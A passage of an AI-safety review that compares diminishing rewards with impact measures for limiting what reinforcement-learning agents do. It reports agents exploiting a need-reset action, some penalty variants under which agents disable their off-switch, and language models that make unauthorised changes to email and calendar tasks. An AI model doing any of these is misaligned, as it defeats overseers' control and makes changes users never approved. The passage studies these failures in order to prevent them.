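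This is surprising because resetting could never earn much. When a need grows, the agent loses as much reward as it will get back by relieving it. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The starting drive was 0.75, so no agent could earn more than 0.75 from its needs, however often it reset them. Metoyer later checked 200 layouts of DoorKey and found that the best solutions earned at least 1.46 in total. The best strategy was to reset once or twice and still reach the goal.

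The agents had not really become addicted to the reset action, either. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and in some settings they used it less often than a random agent would. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that near-random behaviour already collected most of the available relief, and that this obscured the rare reward for reaching the goal.

A small penalty for each reset fixed the problem in the one setting where Metoyer tried it. Agents succeeded in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 would be too small.

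The parallel with diminishing rewards is only partial. Mental rewards don't cancel over time, so an agent that kept clearing its record could earn them without limit. Clearing the record earns no reward by itself, because the agent still has to collect apples afterwards. Sun's agents would probably collect too many apples and leave fewer for the others, rather than neglect their task as Metoyer's did.

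A penalty might also have to be much higher. In the exponential example, a one-step reset saves the agent two steps of waiting and remains worthwhile until the penalty reaches about 0.66 units, so a penalty of 0.1 would not stop it. Tampering could be the best strategy for an agent with diminishing rewards, whereas Metoyer's agents failed to learn theirs.

### The case for bounded goals

Pihlakas (2024) argues in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* that limits still make goals safer. If too much food is as bad as too little, an agent has no reason to gather food endlessly, and less is at stake in each decision. Metoyer agrees that a bound removes the incentive to abandon a task, but found that an agent trained with a standard learning algorithm could abandon it anyway.

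To make agents balance several goals, Pihlakas recommends homeostasis for needs that have a natural limit and diminishing returns for goals that don't, such as making money. In one of his test environments, an agent must eat and drink while collecting both gold and silver, and plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. As gold becomes less valuable, the agent can turn to silver. Sun's agent has nothing else to turn to, so it waits. Pihlakas also rewards sharing directly, which diminishing rewards don't do, by giving an agent a separate cooperation score each time it lets another reach the resources.

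SatisfIA, a research project on non-maximising agents, replaces the idea that "more is better" with target ranges for agents, called aspirations, such as global warming of between zero and two degrees.

Language models seem to have trouble respecting limits even in simple tests. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested them on homeostasis and diminishing returns and found systematic failures that resembled runaway optimisation. Once a model began to pursue one goal without limit, it usually didn't recover, even when its scores turned negative. The models read these scores as text and were not trained on them. Diminishing reward shaping builds the limit into training, so it might have a stronger effect.

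## Does limiting an agent's reward limit its impact on the world?

Diminishing rewards limit an agent's impact only when the impact comes from collecting rewards quickly. An agent can also fence off a resource, break something on the way to it or permanently destroy it, none of which adds to the rewards it has recently collected. Impact measures, a separate family of methods, penalise such changes directly. Sun and colleagues don't discuss them, but the comparison is useful because their strengths and weaknesses are almost the reverse of those of diminishing rewards.

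### What an impact measure needs

A designer can't list everything that a robot shouldn't break. An impact measure instead subtracts a general penalty for changing the world from the reward for the task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write this as

task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The designer has to choose a baseline to compare the world with, a measure of deviation d, and a weight β. The weight should be high enough that a robot crossing a room walks around a vase, but low enough that a robot making an omelette still breaks the eggs.

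The baseline is hard to choose. One option is the state of the world when the agent starts, but the world also changes by itself. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry customer. An agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt, because letting the customer eat it would count as a change.

Another option is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. Suppose an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid a penalty for changing the outcome. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing on that step alone. The agent is then penalized once for the rescue and gains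 nothing by undoing it.

For the deviation, Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which measures how many possible states of the world an agent has put out of its reach:

d = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and reach(x, s) is close to 1 if the agent can get from x to s quickly and 0 if it never can. Breaking a hundred vases incurs a larger penalty than breaking one because it rules out more states. States that become easier to reach don't affect the penalty.

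### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure goals instead of states. The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random and needn't relate to the task. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the return it could get by taking action a in state s and then pursuing goal i as well as possible. It earns nothing for these goals. They serve only to show how much an action changes what the agent could do, compared with doing nothing (∅):

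Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then trains on

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The weight is λ. Scale(s) is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten makes no difference.

The method relies on different goals having a lot in common. For example, smashing factory equipment makes it harder to produce almost anything, including whatever the designer wanted but forgot to specify. In one small grid world, using five random goals was enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner.

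Turner's method also penalizes the agent for becoming more able to pursue a goal. If the agent's operators are about to switch it off, hiding from them improves its prospects for nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. In a test with an off-switch, the agent left the switch alone under the full method, but disabled it under relative reachability and under a version of Turner's method that penalized only losses.

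The penalty can be too small when an action's effects are delayed. Suppose the agent has two steps to disable the switch. Disabling it now differs little from waiting one step, because the agent could still disable it on the next. With γ = 0.996, the unscaled penalty is only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. The full method therefore simulates several steps of inaction after each option, which requires a model of the world. A version without the model failed this test.

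### A larger test in 2020

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in SafeLife, a game in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns rewards for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and nothing for leaving green cells alone. The researchers measured side effects by how far the final pattern of green cells differed from the one that would have developed without the agent.

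The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for that reward and, in the standard set-up, another 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty. The researchers compared it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty. For each task, they generally used four sets of eight random levels and trained five agents on each set.

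| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells to avoid | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

These results are encouraging for a penalty that contained no information about green cells. But the researchers tested the agents on their training levels, and side effects tended to increase with the number of those levels. The results also depended heavily on the penalty's weight, λ. The standard setting raised λ to 0.1 during training, and when the researchers raised it much above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

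### Three things an agent might do to an apple tree

The two methods respond to different acts. The illustrative numbers below use the step function with W = 3 and τ = 2 and an impact penalty with a weight of 1. The penalty has one auxiliary goal, the agent's future access to apples. Access starts at 0.5, and the penalty is the unscaled change in access, as in the 2020 paper.

| Act | Actual reward | Mental reward | Impact penalty |
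|---|---|---|---|
| Take a fourth apple in a row from a tree that regrows | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fence off the tree without eating, raising access to 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| After a pause, take the last apple and kill the tree, cutting access to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Diminishing rewards discourage the agent from taking the fourth apple, but an impact penalty does not. The tree regrows, so the agent's future access to apples is the same as if it had done nothing. An agent with only an impact penalty would take every apple and leave the weak agents with none.

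The fence doesn't add to the rewards the agent has recently collected, so the diminishing rule doesn't discourage it. The agent may even benefit from the fence, as it would from blocking a weak agent's path. Turner's method penalises the fence, but a measure that counted only losses of access would not.

Killing the tree brings full mental reward because the agent has just paused. An agent that plans ahead might spare the tree to have apples later, but near the end of a game it has no reason to. The impact penalty for the loss is 0.5 and the apple's reward is 1, so the agent still gains 0.5. The penalty's weight would have to be above 2 to make killing the tree worse than doing nothing on that step. Dividing by the scale, as in the 2019 formula, would double both penalties in the table, so the penalty here would exactly cancel the apple's reward.

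Slow damage is hard for both methods to prevent. Suppose every apple the agent picks lowers access by 0.01. If the agent pauses once after every three apples, it gets full mental reward for all 50 apples before the tree dies. The impact measure penalizes each loss, but the penalties total only 0.5, against 50 units of reward.

So diminishing rewards miss hoarding that brings no immediate reward, damage to anything outside the reward, and damage that builds up slowly.

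### The difficulty of defining "nothing"

Sun's rule takes little compute and, unlike an impact measure, needs no baseline, world model or auxiliary goals. In SafeLife, Turner's method took 8 GPU-hours per run even with only one auxiliary goal, compared with 6 for PPO.

Impact measures also work only if doing nothing is safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent driving on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing. They also argue that an agent should sometimes undo its own effects. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase. The step-by-step baseline removes the incentive to close the door along with the incentive to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

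A penalty on change can also discourage useful work. If the agent planted a second tree and raised its access to apples from 0.5 to 0.9, it would receive the same penalty of 0.4 as for the fence. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a chemical plant penalized for each kilogram of waste might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. In an online discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, one commenter worries that random auxiliary goals in the real world would mostly concern things like the positions of air molecules.

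Researchers also disagree about how to set the weight. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of useful weights may be so narrow that the designer skips over it, and the agent goes straight from doing nothing to doing harm.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight automatically while the agent is working, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after a safe one. Overman and Bayati prove that this keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below a chosen target. They also replace the auxiliary Q-values with scores from overseers, such as smaller language models. The proof still assumes that enough caution eventually prevents harm, so the fallback action has to be safe, and somebody has to notice when harm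 occurs.

Another approach drops the do-nothing baseline and specifies what the agent is allowed to change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this approach to test 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved the user's goal about equally often, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Checking whether a change was permitted is easier than working out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but someone has to write the permissions for each task.

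### Whose options count?

An impact penalty doesn't necessarily protect other agents. Turner's method measures what the agent itself could achieve, so it penalises the fence because the strong agent gains access, not because the weak agents lose it. If the strong agent locks a gate and keeps the only key, but its own access stays at 0.5, it receives no penalty, even though no other agent can reach the tree.

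*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already described side effects as a stand-in for what really matters, which is harm to others. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count that harm directly by adding the returns that others can expect to the agent's own reward. When the agent finishes its task in state s′, it receives

α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

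Each V is a guess at how valuable that state is to others, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The coefficient α₂ sets how much weight the agent gives to others' prospects. One variant compares those prospects with what they were at the start and counts only losses, so it is an impact measure for other people's options.

In one experiment, two agents each need a key to enter a factory and make a box, but there is only one key. Both act at the same time, so the caring agent trains on its own reward plus α₂ times the other agent's reward.

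- With α₂ below 1/90, it leaves with the key. It scores −24 and the other agent scores −123.
- With α₂ between 1/90 and 1, it returns the key on its way out. This costs it 1 point and saves the other agent 90, so the scores are −25 and −33.
- With α₂ above 1, it lets the other agent go first. The scores swap to −33 and −25, with no gain in total.

A very small amount of concern was therefore enough to prevent most of the harm. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) gives an example closer to Sun's apples, in which a robot cook in a shared kitchen doesn't finish the milk if others might need it. Sun's agent would leave the milk only if it had recently had plenty. Counting others' needs could protect weak agents even when resources are scarce and diminishing rewards stop working.

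Alamdari and colleagues' approach requires information about the other agents. They assume that these agents follow fixed policies and that the caring agent has a reasonable idea of what they want. They don't explain how the caring agent would get this information, or how to compare agents whose rewards are on different scales. Caring about one agent can also hurt another. In a second example, an agent that cares a lot about its neighbour's garden builds a fence around it, and a third agent has to take a longer route.

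In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) also object that impact measures take the agent's point of view. They propose that an AI system should increase people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, with extra weight on the people with the least power. Their proposal, so far theoretical, applies diminishing returns to what people can do instead of what an agent collects. *HarvestBench* (2026) extends the question to animals by testing whether language models will spend fuel to avoid killing them when the task never mentions them.

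### Combining the two

A designer could use both methods in one reward:

R × F(I) − λ × (1/n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where n is the number of auxiliary goals. With the illustrative numbers above, the fourth apple is worth 0, the fence −0.4 and killing the tree 0.5. The combination discourages the fence and removes the reward for the fourth apple, but it still needs a higher weight to save the tree.

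The penalty has to stay outside the multiplication by F(I). If a designer multiplied it too, as Sun and colleagues do with the potential in their hunting game, the step function would reduce the penalty to zero whenever the agent had collected enough, and the agent could then build fences without being penalized.

Protecting weak agents reliably would require some of the Q-values to measure what those agents can obtain. The strong agent would then need information about the others, which it doesn't need in Sun's original design.

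No published work appears to have tested this combination. Sun and colleagues turned to enforcement in their 2019 paper and did not add an impact penalty. The Gathering game would also need changes to test an impact penalty properly, because its apples always grow back and its agents can only move or stand still.
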